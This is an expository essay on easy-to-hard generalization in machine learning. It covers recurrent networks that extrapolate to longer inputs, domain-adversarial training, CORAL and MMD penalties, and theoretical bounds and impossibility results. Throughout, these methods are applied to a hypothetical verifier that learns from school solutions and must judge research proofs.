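Column addition shows how short problems can cover a long one without any periodic function. A pupil works through the columns from right to left. Each column has two digits and an incoming carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, and each case determines the digit to write and the carry to pass on. All 200 cases can occur in the middle column of a three-digit sum. A fifty-digit sum has probability zero under a distribution of three-digit sums, but each of its columns is a case that three-digit sums cover.

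The representation here is the state of the calculation at one column. It leaves out the column's position, so the fortieth column of a long sum can look the same as the second column of a short one. This is harmless because position doesn't affect what the pupil should write. The states also occur about as often in long sums as in short ones. If the digits are random, a carry reaches the middle column of a three-digit sum 45% of the time and a column deep inside a long sum about 50% of the time.

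Even when the training data covers the steps, the whole answer can be wrong, because errors add up. If a learned rule errs independently on 1% of columns, it gets 97% of three-digit sums right but only about 61% of fifty-digit sums. In general, the chance of any mistake is at most the number of columns times the error rate per column, since every carry before the first mistake is correct.

A network also has to be able to repeat the step often enough. An ordinary feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers, while a recurrent network can apply the same block of layers as many times as its user chooses. According to *DART* (2026), a study of easy-to-hard training, an early recurrent network called the Neural GPU learned addition and multiplication and generalized to sequences of arbitrary length.

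Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, tested recurrent networks on three kinds of puzzle. In the simplest, the network reads a string of bits and reports, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd. Each step needs only the next bit and the running result, so there are four cases. They trained the networks on 32-bit strings and tested them on longer ones. With about as many iterations as in training, the networks got 25% to 35% of 40-bit strings entirely right. With more iterations, they got over 90%. Feed-forward networks with 132, 264 and 528 layers never exceeded 53%, so depth alone doesn't explain the difference. In the recurrent network's successive outputs, the early bits settled first and the later ones followed in order, much as if someone were working through the string by hand.

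On mazes, networks trained on 9×9 grids solved about half of 13×13 grids with the 20 iterations used in training, and over 70% with five more. Extra iterations also helped on chess puzzles, but only modestly. The easy chess puzzles were those with low difficulty ratings, and a puzzle with a high rating doesn't necessarily require more of the same steps. Schwarzschild and colleagues leave open whether the ratings track the amount of computation a puzzle requires.

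These networks deteriorated when they ran for much longer than in training. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call this overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, and they made two changes to prevent it. They fed the original problem back into the block at every iteration, so that errors in the internal state could not erase it. They also ran the network for a random number of iterations, then trained it to finish from that point in a random number of further iterations. This discouraged the network from learning behaviour tied to a particular iteration, such as the fifth. With both changes, networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved mazes as large as 201×201 with high success rates, and networks trained on 32-bit strings worked well on 512-bit ones.

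Both changes should make the internal state late in a long run resemble states that occur in short runs. This is an interpretation of the accuracy figures, since neither paper compared the internal vectors for small and large problems.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, examined what Bansal and colleagues' maze network had learned. After 3,000 iterations, it solved all of their test mazes up to 99×99, with 100 mazes at each size. But every training maze started at a dead end, with only one open square next to the start. When the start could have several open neighbours, accuracy fell from 100% to 72% on 9×9 mazes, the size used in training, and stayed roughly as low on larger ones. Accuracy also dropped sharply on mazes with loops, which the training data also lacked, and further iterations didn't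 help.

The network had apparently learned something close to dead-end filling, a method that blocks off dead ends until only the path remains. Its output agreed with that method on 98.8% of 143,000 test mazes. Deciding whether a square is a dead end requires only the square and its neighbours, which may be why training on small mazes prepared the network so well for large ones. But true dead-end filling would also handle a start with several open neighbours, while the network's rule evidently didn't extend to that local pattern, which it had never seen in training.

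The word "hard" can mislead here, because a larger maze is not necessarily harder for the network. It reliably solved mazes more than a hundred times the area of its training mazes, but often failed on small ones with an unfamiliar first square. Retraining on a set with even a tiny fraction of looped mazes greatly improved performance on loops, but the added variety did not improve generalization to larger mazes.

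A step would be familiar to the verifier if it resembled an inference in a school solution. If a research proof consisted only of forty such steps, a verifier that checked them one at a time might be able to check the whole proof. But there is no fixed list of possible inferences, and a research proof may depend on one that no school solution contains.

### Making a two-hop question land in the right place

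A two-hop question combines two facts, such as who wrote a certain novel and where that author was born. Language models often get each fact right but fail to name the birthplace without first writing out the author's name. *Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) describes a way to train small models to answer such questions without showing them any.

Lin and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial one-hop facts, in which a leads to b and b leads to c. The models failed completely on two-hop questions, which required going from a to c. The intermediate item b had appeared as an output in one set of facts and as an input in the other, and nothing in the training connected the two roles. Lin and colleagues then added examples in which b was both the input and the correct output. In the simplest version of the task, models trained with these examples answered two-hop questions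 well.

A simplified model shows why. Each symbol in the question has a row of scores, one for each possible answer, and the model adds up the rows and picks the answer with the highest total. The symbols for the two relations mostly select a category. The first raises the scores of all authors, and the second raises those of all cities. To fit the added examples, the row for b must give b itself a high score, and to fit the second set of facts, it must also give c a high score. Training tends towards low-rank solutions, which build many rows from a few shared patterns. Because the row for a must also give b a high score, it comes to share b's pattern, including the high score for c. When the second relation then raises the scores of all cities, c gets the highest total. Without the added examples, the row for a contains almost no information about which city is correct.

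So the two-hop question that starts at *a* ends up close to the one-hop question that starts at *b*. This is harmless because the two questions have the same answer.

Lin and colleagues prove that the simplified model answers every two-hop question correctly if it reaches the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a quantity that is small for low-rank tables of scores. They don't prove that ordinary training reaches this solution, although the scores it learned looked very similar. Accuracy also fell as they connected each a to more possible answers, though it fell more slowly in models that started from very small weights. Still, anyone can label an example that only repeats its input, so developers can sometimes help easy data cover hard questions by adding more easy data of the right kind.

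### A known input plus a known difference

*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes a new input as a training input, called the anchor, plus a difference. Suppose the training inputs lie between 20 and 40 and the new input is 45. The method can write 45 as 35 + 10. The training data contain 35 and pairs that differ by 10, such as 22 and 32, so only the combination is new. During training, the network learns to predict the answer for one training input from another training input and the difference between them. The paper calls this approach transductive because it predicts by comparing the new input with training examples.

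New combinations are manageable only if the answers have a simple structure. Imagine a table with anchors as rows and differences as columns, in which each entry is a row number multiplied by a column number. If the first row reads 2, 6 and the second row begins with 3, the missing entry must be 9. The network uses a richer version of the same idea. It turns the difference and the anchor into two vectors of p numbers each, f(Δx) and g(x′), and answers with their inner product, a sum of p products. The sine fits this form with only two products:

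sin(x′ + Δx) = sin x′ · cos Δx + cos x′ · sin Δx

Their theorem has three conditions. The training data must cover everything except the new corner of the table, with no needed part too rare. The true answer must be a sum of p such products. And the entries that link the known rows and columns must vary enough to determine all p of them. In the small table, a zero in place of the 2 would leave the missing entry undetermined. If the conditions hold and the training error is small enough, then

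error on new inputs ≤ training error × κ² (1 + 64 M⁴/σ⁴)

where κ measures how rare the needed combinations are in training, M is the largest size of an answer, and σ now measures how varied the known entries are. With κ = 2 and M = 2σ, the multiplier is 4,100, so the guarantee is worth something only when the training error is tiny.

In experiments, the method extended periodic functions accurately but did much worse on polynomials. Netanyahu and colleagues attribute this to the low-rank structure of periodic functions. That cannot be the whole explanation, because polynomials have low-rank structure too. For example, the square of x′ + Δx is a sum of three products. The real obstacle may be the variety requirement, since different powers of x look very similar over a short range.

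The method also extends only as far beyond the training range as that range is wide. If the training inputs run from 20 to 40, no two differ by more than 20, so an input of 65, which is 25 from the nearest training input, is too far away. Within that limit, the method can work well. A simulated robot arm learned to push objects to goals on one side of a table, then had to push them to goals on the other side. With this method, the objects ended up 0.02 units from their goals on average, compared with 0.258 for an ordinary network.

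All this assumes that subtracting one input from another gives something meaningful. That is true of positions on a table, but nobody knows how to subtract a school solution from a research proof. Netanyahu and colleagues name the need for a representation in which such differences are meaningful as a main limitation.

Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, apply the same idea to whole tasks. In their example, a cannon has fired test shots at speeds between 30 and 60, but hitting the target requires a speed of 65. Their method starts from the known trajectory at 60 and applies what it has learned about how an increase of 5 changes a trajectory. The change can also be an extra step, such as adding a term to turn a polynomial of degree 8 into one of degree 9, or a new combination of known functions, such as the sine of x². They report that the method substantially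 outperforms existing ones on new tasks, but warn that the new task must be related to known ones.

The version with an added step most closely resembles going from short proofs to long ones. But unless someone supplies a description of the new task, the method needs a few solved examples to determine how the new task relates to the old ones. The verifier's developers would then still need expert verdicts on a few research proofs.

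### When the answer depends only on what stays the same

Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, give a more general account of when an input outside the training data can be safe. They suppose that two hidden factors produce every input. The label depends only on an invariant factor c, and everything else belongs to a changing factor s:

x = g(c, s) and y = g_y(c)

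In a photograph of a cow, c is the cow and s might be the background. A new input may have a value of s never seen in training, but training must have covered its value of c. If a representation recovers c and drops s, a head trained on easy data can be applied directly to the new input.

Their definition of recovery requires two inputs to have the same representation if and only if they have the same value of c. Giving inputs with the same c one representation creates the overlap, and keeping different values of c separate prevents harmful merging.

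Whether recovery is possible depends on how much of the input s can change. If s can change every part of it, as a new camera angle changes every pixel, Kong and colleagues require that c take finitely many values, that inputs with different values of c be clearly separated, and that the new s be close to the training range. A cat photographed from a slightly unusual angle still looks like a cat, but from behind it could be mistaken for another animal. If s changes only a limited part of the input, the new s can be arbitrarily far from the training range. A cow is recognizable even on the moon because the new background doesn't change the cow's pixels. Under either set of conditions, a single unlabelled example of the new kind can be enough for recovery.

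The verifier fits the first case better, since length, notation and subject affect a whole text. Research proofs are also very different from school solutions in all three, so the condition that s stay close is doubtful. A more basic problem is that c may change too. If research proofs go wrong in ways that school solutions never do, the factor that determines the verdict is outside the training range, and recovering it perfectly would not help.

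The developers cannot observe c, but they can observe the vectors their network produces for both piles and keep training it until the two sets of vectors look the same.

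## Training a model to hide the difference between easy and hard

Feature alignment means training φ so that easy and hard data have the same distribution of representations. It needs verdicts only for the school solutions. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (Wilson and Cook, 2018) reports that most of the recent methods for moving from labelled to unlabelled data worked this way.

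### A bound on hard error

The usual justification is a theorem from *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010). It applies to any predictor h in a chosen family H, such as all the verifiers that a given network could become. In the form that Johansson and colleagues give, it reads

hard error(h) ≤ easy error(h) + divergence + joint error

The divergence measures how differently two predictors can relate to each other on the two kinds of data:

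divergence = maximum over h, h′ in H of | P_easy(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − P_hard(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) |

The divergence is large if two verifiers in H nearly always agree on school solutions but often disagree on research proofs. The joint error is the smallest sum of easy error and hard error that any single predictor in H can achieve. It is small if one verifier in H could do well on both school solutions and research proofs, even if training never finds it.

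Suppose the trained verifier errs on 2% of school solutions, the divergence is 0.10, and the best single verifier errs on 1% of school solutions and 4% of research proofs. The bound then guarantees that the trained verifier errs on at most 2% + 10% + (1% + 4%) = 17% of research proofs.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. Let h* be the predictor with the smallest joint error.

1. If h is wrong about a hard problem, then either h* is wrong about it too or h and h* disagree. So the hard error of h is at most the hard error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on hard data.
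2. By the definition of the divergence, their rate of disagreement on hard data is at most their rate of disagreement on easy data plus the divergence.
3. If h and h* disagree on an easy problem, one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement on easy data is at most the easy error of h plus the easy error of h*.

Adding these up gives the bound. No step requires the easy and hard data to overlap, which is much of the theorem's appeal.

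For raw texts, though, the bound is useless. One verifier might accept everything, and another might accept only texts shorter than twenty lines. They agree on every short school solution and disagree on every long research proof, so the divergence is 1 and the bound exceeds 100%. If φ removed all information about length, no head could behave like the second verifier, and the divergence might fall.

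This suggests a training method. The developers can measure easy error from their labels and estimate the divergence from unlabelled vectors, so they can train φ and f to make both small:

minimise: easy error of f(φ(x)) + λ · distance(easy vectors, hard vectors)

The penalty weight λ sets how much accuracy on easy data training may give up for a smaller distance between easy and hard representations. The objective omits the joint error because computing it requires labels for the hard data. Researchers assume the joint error stays small, but Johansson and colleagues point out that it may grow as φ changes. For the verifier, this means assuming that some head could judge both school solutions and research proofs from vectors that no longer show which of the two they represent.

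### Domain-adversarial training

In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) used the bound to derive the best-known method of this kind, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). Besides the head, a DANN has an encoder that computes φ(x) and a domain classifier that predicts from φ(x) whether x came from the easy or the hard data.

With the batch size that Ganin and colleagues used for images, one training step for the verifier would go like this:

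1. The developers draw 64 school solutions with verdicts and 64 research proofs without them.
2. The encoder turns all 128 texts into vectors.
3. The head judges the 64 school vectors, and the developers compute the verdict loss, which is high when the head is wrong.
4. The domain classifier guesses the pile for all 128 vectors, and the developers compute the pile loss in the same way. This takes no expert, since they know which pile each text came from.
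5. The head's weights move to lower the verdict loss, and the domain classifier's weights move to lower the pile loss. The encoder's weights move to lower the verdict loss minus λ times the pile loss.

Training therefore adjusts the encoder to raise the pile loss and the domain classifier to lower it. If the domain classifier relies on a number in the vector that tracks length, the next update adjusts the encoder to make that number less informative about length. Training ideally ends when the domain classifier does no better than chance and the head still judges school solutions well.

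Standard software adjusts all the weights to lower one loss, so Ganin and colleagues insert a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier. The layer passes the encoder's vector forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on its way back to the encoder. Ordinary training then adjusts the classifier to tell the domains apart and the encoder to make that harder.

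Ganin and colleagues showed the effect in a toy experiment. They generated 300 labelled points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class, and 300 unlabelled points from the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden neurons classified all the original points correctly but got some of the rotated ones wrong, and most of its neurons roughly captured the angle of rotation. DANN classified both sets perfectly, and it lacked the two most common neuron patterns found in the ordinary network.

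The penalty weight matters a great deal. In the image experiments, it started at 0 and rose towards 1 according to

λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

where p is the fraction of training completed. It reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. The slow start protects the encoder from the domain classifier's early guesses, which are mostly noise.

Choosing λ is difficult because the developers have no labels for the hard data to check it against. For their smaller experiments, Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation. They trained a classifier on labelled easy data and unlabelled hard data, then used it to label the hard data. Next they trained a reverse classifier with the roles switched, treating the hard data as labelled and the easy data as unlabelled. They chose the λ whose reverse classifier did best on held-out easy labels. This check can miss errors. If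 the verifier swapped "correct" and "incorrect" on research proofs, the reverse classifier could swap them back and still score well.

DANN training can also stall. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) notes that DANN's objective is vulnerable to vanishing gradients. With a standard domain classifier, the encoder's training signal is proportional to one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct domain. That factor is 0.5 when the classifier is at chance, but only 0.001 when it gives the correct domain a probability of 99.9%, so the encoder hardly learns to make the domains less distinguishable. School solutions and research proofs are so easy to tell apart that the verifier's training could well start in this state.

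Several variants change the encoder or the domain classifier. In DANN, easy and hard data share one encoder, while ADDA allows a separate encoder for each. *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019) describes a network with a separate domain classifier for each block of layers. *DART*, a 2018 image-classification method unrelated to the easy-to-hard study of the same name, gives the domain classifier the representation combined with the answer. For the verifier, DART would match school solutions marked correct with research proofs marked correct, but the marks on the research proofs would be the verifier's own predictions.

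A domain classifier that fails doesn't prove that the divergence is small. Ganin and colleagues say that the domain classifier must be able to compute every function the head can. Even that may not be enough, because the divergence depends on where two heads disagree. In the earlier example, the easy vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the hard ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A head that uses the first number and a head that uses the second agree on every easy vector and disagree on every hard one, so the divergence is 1. A domain classifier that uses either number alone still gets 50% accuracy.

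### Penalties without a domain classifier

The developers could instead add a distance between the two sets of vectors to the verdict loss. With an MMD penalty, this distance is the squared MMD between the vectors for the same 64 school solutions and 64 research proofs. This method needs no second network, but the developers would have to choose a bandwidth.

CORAL matches covariances, which measure how much each number in the vector varies and how each pair of numbers varies together. The developers would compute one covariance matrix for school solutions and one for research proofs, then penalise the sum of the squared differences between their entries. CORAL has no bandwidth to choose, but a vector of 512 numbers has 131,328 distinct variances and covariances. Estimates from 64 examples of each kind would be very noisy, so the developers would want much larger batches.

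In the earlier example, easy and hard vectors differ only in the mean of one number out of 512. A covariance penalty is zero here, because shifting a mean leaves every covariance unchanged. The squared MMD is only about 0.02 with a bandwidth of 32. A domain classifier can use that number to separate easy vectors from hard ones almost perfectly, so DANN would push by far the hardest to remove the difference. Whether that is desirable depends on what the number represents.

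In an early comparison on photographs of office objects, Ganin and colleagues trained models on labelled pictures from Amazon's website and tested them on webcam pictures. Ordinary training on the labelled pictures reached 64.2% accuracy, an MMD method by Long and Wang reached 68.5%, and DANN reached 73.0%. When the labelled pictures came from a high-quality camera instead, all three scored between 96.0% and 96.4%.

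### Digits on photographs

Feature alignment became popular largely because of results like those in the table below. For the first row, Ganin and colleagues took patches of colour photographs and inverted the colours wherever a handwritten digit from MNIST had a stroke. People find these digits only slightly harder to read than plain ones, but a network trained on plain digits was much less accurate on them.

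| Labelled data → test data | Easy labels only | DANN with unlabelled test-type data | Labels for test-type data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits → digits on photographs | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic house numbers → real ones | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Real house numbers → plain digits | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic road signs → real ones | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

DANN closed between 43% and 80% of the gap between the first and last columns without using any labels for the new kind of image. Ganin and colleagues also plotted the representations in two dimensions and found that accuracy on the new images correlated closely with how much the two kinds of image overlapped in the plots.

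DANN worked when going from house numbers to plain digits but failed in the other direction, where it did not improve on the ordinary network's accuracy of about 25%. House numbers are more varied, so a network trained on them already gives plain digits somewhat similar representations, while a network trained on plain digits represents the two very differently. The verifier has to go in the direction that failed, from simple, uniform examples to messy ones.

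The gains were also much smaller on text. Ganin and colleagues trained classifiers to tell favourable from unfavourable Amazon reviews for one type of product, such as books, and tested them on another, such as kitchen appliances. Averaged over twelve pairs of product types, accuracy was 76.1% with ordinary training and 76.3% with DANN. DANN was more accurate on nine pairs, tied on one and less accurate on two.

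Another method, mSDA, raised accuracy far more. It learns features from unlabelled reviews of both products by reconstructing the reviews from corrupted copies. An ordinary network trained on these features averaged 80.3% accuracy, and DANN trained on them averaged 81.3%. Yet a classifier could tell the two products apart more easily from mSDA's features than from the raw reviews. This doesn't strictly contradict the theory, although Ganin and colleagues remark that it seems to. The theorem only gives an upper limit on hard error, and the error can be low even when the limit is high. But the results suggest that there are other, better ways to transfer from easy to hard data than hiding the difference between them.

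### Larger comparisons

By the early 2020s, researchers were testing these methods on many collections at once, with less favorable results. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) built DomainBed, a testbed of seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained on all but one domain, tested on the remaining one, and gave every method the same tuning budget. When they chose settings using only the training domains, average accuracy was 66.6% for ordinary training, 67.5% for CORAL, 66.1% for DANN and 63.3% for MMD.

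This setting is called domain generalization, where the methods get no data from the test domain. DANN could therefore only make the training domains look like one another, whereas the verifier's developers have plenty of unlabelled research proofs. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* by Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) is closer to the verifier's situation, because it added unlabelled data to eight datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue images from a new hospital and wildlife photographs from new camera locations. The researchers tried feature alignment and other ways of using the unlabelled data, with only limited success.

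Later work hasn't overturned this. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) write in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that on realistic benchmarks, ordinary training often beats methods that look for invariant predictors. The reasons they give are that the training data usually don't reveal which features are invariant and that a predictor restricted to those features may be weak. For the verifier, a representation that keeps only what school solutions and research proofs share might discard much of what a referee would use.

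DANN does help a lot in some cases. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, trained networks from scratch on two collections of object pictures, Office-31 and Office-Home. The table shows their results averaged over six transfers in each collection. CDAN is a method related to DANN. The last row is their own method, which combines DANN's kind of training with contrastive learning.

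| Trained from scratch | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3% | 9.7% |
| DANN | 29.1% | 9.3% |
| CDAN | 14.7% | 9.2% |
| Jiao and colleagues' method (same type of network) | 24.7% | 7.4% |

Nearly all of DANN's advantage on Office-31 comes from the two transfers between the high-quality camera and the webcam. From camera to webcam, DANN raised the accuracy of a network trained from scratch from 28.9% to 63.4%. On the same transfer, Ganin and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and got 96.1% without DANN and 96.4% with it. The comparison is rough because the networks and procedures differ, but pretraining seems to have given almost all of the benefit that DANN gave the network trained from scratch. The verifier would also start from a pretrained model.

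Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *MASH-Bench*, report another favourable result, on records of mass shootings in the United States. They trained on three curated databases and tested on a fourth that lacks five of their fields. The task was to find the incidents in the highest of four severity classes. DANN raised recall, the share of those incidents that the model found, by 0.282 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.47), while CORAL and importance weighting found none. This is weak evidence, since the fourth database had only 2 or 11 such incidents among 6,162, depending on the definition, and most of the incidents the model flagged were still not in that class. The class was also far more common in the training databases, and such a difference can itself make feature alignment harmful.

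CORAL did better than DANN in DomainBed but worse here, so there is little basis for recommending one penalty over another for the verifier. None of these benchmarks involves long proofs, and in most of them the new data differ from the training data more in appearance than in difficulty.

### Transfer while the difference stays visible

Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) found a more systematic version of the mSDA puzzle in *Connect, Not Collapse*. They studied contrastive pretraining, in which a network learns from unlabelled data by comparing altered copies of its inputs, such as cropped or recoloured photographs. Training pulls the representations of copies of the same photograph together and pushes those of different photographs apart. The researchers pretrained a network on unlabelled easy and hard data, then trained it on easy labels in the usual way. It performed competitively with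 strong domain adaptation methods, even though its representations of easy and hard data remained clearly distinguishable.

Their explanation, as Jiao and colleagues summarise it, depends on how inputs are connected in an augmentation graph. Two inputs are strongly connected if altering them often produces similar results. For example, altering a sketch of a cat and a photograph of a cat may turn both into something like a grey outline with pointed ears. Training then pulls the sketch and the photograph towards each other because both can produce that outline.

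A simplified case with four groups shows why this can be enough: correct school solutions, incorrect school solutions, correct research proofs and incorrect research proofs. Let ρ be the strength of the connection within a group, and let the connections between groups be

- α between solutions with the same verdict from different piles,
- β between solutions with different verdicts from the same pile,
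- γ between solutions that differ in both verdict and pile.

One form of contrastive learning approximately finds the strongest patterns in the table of connections. With four groups there are four possible patterns:

| Pattern | Correct school | Incorrect school | Correct research | Incorrect research | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ρ + α + β + γ |
| Verdict | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | ρ + α − β − γ |
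| Pile | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | ρ + β − α − γ |
| Mixed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | ρ + γ − α − β |

If the representation has room for only three numbers, it drops the weakest pattern. The verdict pattern is stronger than the mixed one exactly when α > γ, and the pile pattern is stronger exactly when β > γ. If both hold, the representation keeps the constant, the verdict and the pile. Only the verdict number varies among school solutions, so a head trained on them with the smallest possible weights uses that number alone. It then classifies every research proof correctly, even though another number in the vector identifies each text's pile exactly.

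With ρ = 1, α = 0.05, β = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, the strengths are 1.16, 0.94, 1.04 and 0.86. The pile shows up more strongly than the verdict, but the transfer still works perfectly, with zero error on the hard problems. A head that accepts everything and a head that rejects anything whose pile number is −1 agree on all the school solutions and disagree on all the research proofs. The divergence is therefore 1, so the bound is uninformative here.

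If γ rises to 0.08, the strengths become 1.23, 0.87, 0.97 and 0.93, and the representation drops the verdict instead. The head then has to use the mixed pattern, which matches the verdict on school solutions and is the opposite of it on research proofs, so the head gets every school solution right and every research proof wrong.

So contrastive pretraining requires the alterations to connect easy and hard solutions that share a verdict more strongly than those that don't, instead of requiring easy and hard data to look the same. This is believable for photographs, since a crop of a cat is usually still recognizable as a cat, but much less clear for proofs. If the developers altered solutions by taking excerpts, an excerpt from a flawed research proof would usually miss the flawed step and look just like an excerpt from a valid one. α and γ would then be nearly equal, and the representation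 could easily lose the verdict. Renaming variables preserves the verdict, but it will never make a forty-step proof resemble a school solution.

### Using the difference

Some recent methods go further and use the difference between domains to make better predictions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, argue that invariance is too strict when the right way to judge an input varies with its domain. Their network computes two representations of each input, one for its content and one for its style. They train a separate head on the content for each labelled domain. When unlabelled data from a new domain arrive, they measure the distance dₑ between its distribution of styles and that of each labelled domain e, and average the heads of the nearest domains with weights

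wₑ = exp(−dₑ/τ) / (sum of exp(−dⱼ/τ) over those domains)

where τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. With τ = 1, heads from domains at distances 1 and 3 would get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Jiang and colleagues report gains in accuracy on satellite images and on wildlife photographs.

The verifier's developers could train separate heads on solutions from different schools, subjects and levels, each marked by its own standard, and combine the heads based on the style of the research proofs. But the method assumes that domains with similar styles need similar rules, and its guarantee assumes that the new domain comes from the same population as the labelled ones. Research proofs, unlike solutions from a new school, would not meet that second condition, and even the closest head's rule could be very different from the one they need.

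Kostin and colleagues instead ask how much a few hard labels would help. They study linear regression where several candidate predictors are trained on plentiful easy data and at least one of them is good on the hard data. If the other candidates' error on the hard data is at least Δ higher, the paper's procedure can identify a good one from roughly 1/Δ hard labels, times a factor that grows slowly with the number of candidates. No method can do it reliably with many fewer. Comparing the candidates' scores on the hard labels may take on the order of 1/Δ² labels. For Δ = 0.05, leaving out constants, the procedure needs about 20 labels and the comparison may need about 400.

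This result doesn't carry over directly to a language model that grades proofs, but it suggests a use for a small amount of refereeing. At First Proof's rate, labelling 20 proofs would take 40 to 60 referee reports, which is expensive but possible. Without any labelled research proofs, the developers could measure only the error on school solutions and the distance between the two sets of vectors. Training could reduce both to zero while the verifier got worse on research proofs.

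## When matched representations merge problems with different answers

A network can get every easy problem right, give easy and hard problems exactly the same distribution of vectors, and still get every hard problem wrong. This can happen even when another predictor would get every problem right. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that can be checked by hand.

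### A map that reverses the answers

Each input x is a single number. Easy inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right answer is 1 above −1/2 and 0 below it. Hard inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the right answer is 1 below 3/2 and 0 above it. The rule "answer 1 if x is between −1/2 and 3/2" gets everything right, so the joint error is 0.

Now let φ add 1 to every easy input and subtract 1 from every hard one. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the distance between their distributions is zero by any measure.

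| Input x | Pile | φ(x) | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | Easy | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1.2 | Hard | 0.2 | 1 |
| −0.2 | Easy | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1.8 | Hard | 0.8 | 0 |

At every position, the easy problem and the hard problem need opposite answers, so any head gets exactly one of them wrong, and its easy error and hard error add up to 100%. A head with an easy error of 2% has a hard error of 98%, and further training on easy labels only raises the hard error.

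The three-term bound on hard error still holds, but it equals 1 both before and after the map, so it rules out no error rate. Before the map, the easy error and the joint error are 0. The divergence is 1 because a rule that always answers 0 and a rule that answers 1 only between 1 and 2 agree on all easy inputs and disagree on all hard ones. After the map, the divergence is 0 and the joint error is 1. The map has only moved the problem from the divergence, which developers can estimate without hard labels, to the joint error, which they cannot.

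A different map would have worked. Suppose φ still adds 1 to the easy inputs but sends each hard input x to 2 − x. The hard inputs again spread evenly between 0 and 1, but in reverse order, so 1.2 lands on 0.8 and 1.8 lands on 0.2. Easy and hard problems at the same position now have the same answer, so one head gets them all right. Both maps achieve zero easy error and a perfect match. If we connect each map's two pieces with a straight line across the inputs between 0 and 1, where there is no data, both maps have two bends, so a preference for simpler maps would not obviously favour the good one.

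Zhao and colleagues contrast this with a map that sends every input to the same vector. That map also makes the two sets of representations match, but the head can no longer answer the easy problems. The easy labels therefore reveal this failure, although they cannot reveal the reversal.

### Two features that fit equally well

Johansson and colleagues give an example in which φ only has to choose between two features. Each input is a point in a square, with horizontal coordinate x(1) and vertical coordinate x(2), both between −1 and 1. Easy inputs fill the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, and hard inputs fill the other two. The correct answer is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half.

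| Quadrant | Pile | Right answer | "1 if x(2) is positive" | "1 if x(1) is negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | Easy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower right | Easy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper right | Hard | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower left | Hard | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Whichever coordinate φ keeps, both piles spread evenly from −1 to 1, so the match is perfect. Both rules also have an easy error of 0. But the rule based on x(2) has a hard error of 0, and the rule based on x(1) has a hard error of 1. (The printed example gives the rule "answer 1 if the feature is positive" for both coordinates and mislabels one of them in its conclusion. On x(1), the printed rule would get every easy problem wrong.)

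For the verifier, x(2) might be the soundness of the argument and x(1) its length compared with other solutions in the same set. Suppose the flawed school solutions are the longer ones, because students who go wrong ramble, while the flawed research proofs are the shorter ones, because they skip the hardest step. A verifier that accepts the shorter ones would then be right about every school solution and wrong about every research proof.

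Both features do equally well on the training objective, so it gives the developers no reason to prefer either. Reverse validation doesn't help, because a reverse classifier trained on the wrong labels from the x(1) rule still gets every easy problem right. A single correct label on a hard problem would be enough to identify the right rule, because the two rules disagree on every hard problem.

Johansson and colleagues point out that this problem meets a very favourable condition, because a representation exists that makes the two piles match and allows perfect answers on both. Feature alignment needs such a representation, but its existence doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

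### Why no method can choose from these data

Two worlds can have the same inputs but different rules for the right answer. In the first, the right answer is 1 when x(2) is positive, and in the second, it is 1 when x(1) is negative. The easy labels and the unlabelled hard inputs are the same in both worlds, so any method behaves the same way in both. But each hard problem has opposite right answers in the two worlds, so the method's error rates on the hard problems add up to 1. It therefore gets half or more of the hard problems wrong in at least one world.

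Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) turn this kind of argument into general theorems in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. In one construction, easy and hard points alternate along a line. With 1,000 points of each kind, the numbers of easy and hard points in any interval differ by at most one, so the divergence is at most 0.001 for heads that apply a single threshold. All the easy points have the answer 0. The hard points could all have the answer 0 or all have the answer 1, and the data fit both possibilities. Covariate shift holds in either case, because no point is both easy and hard.

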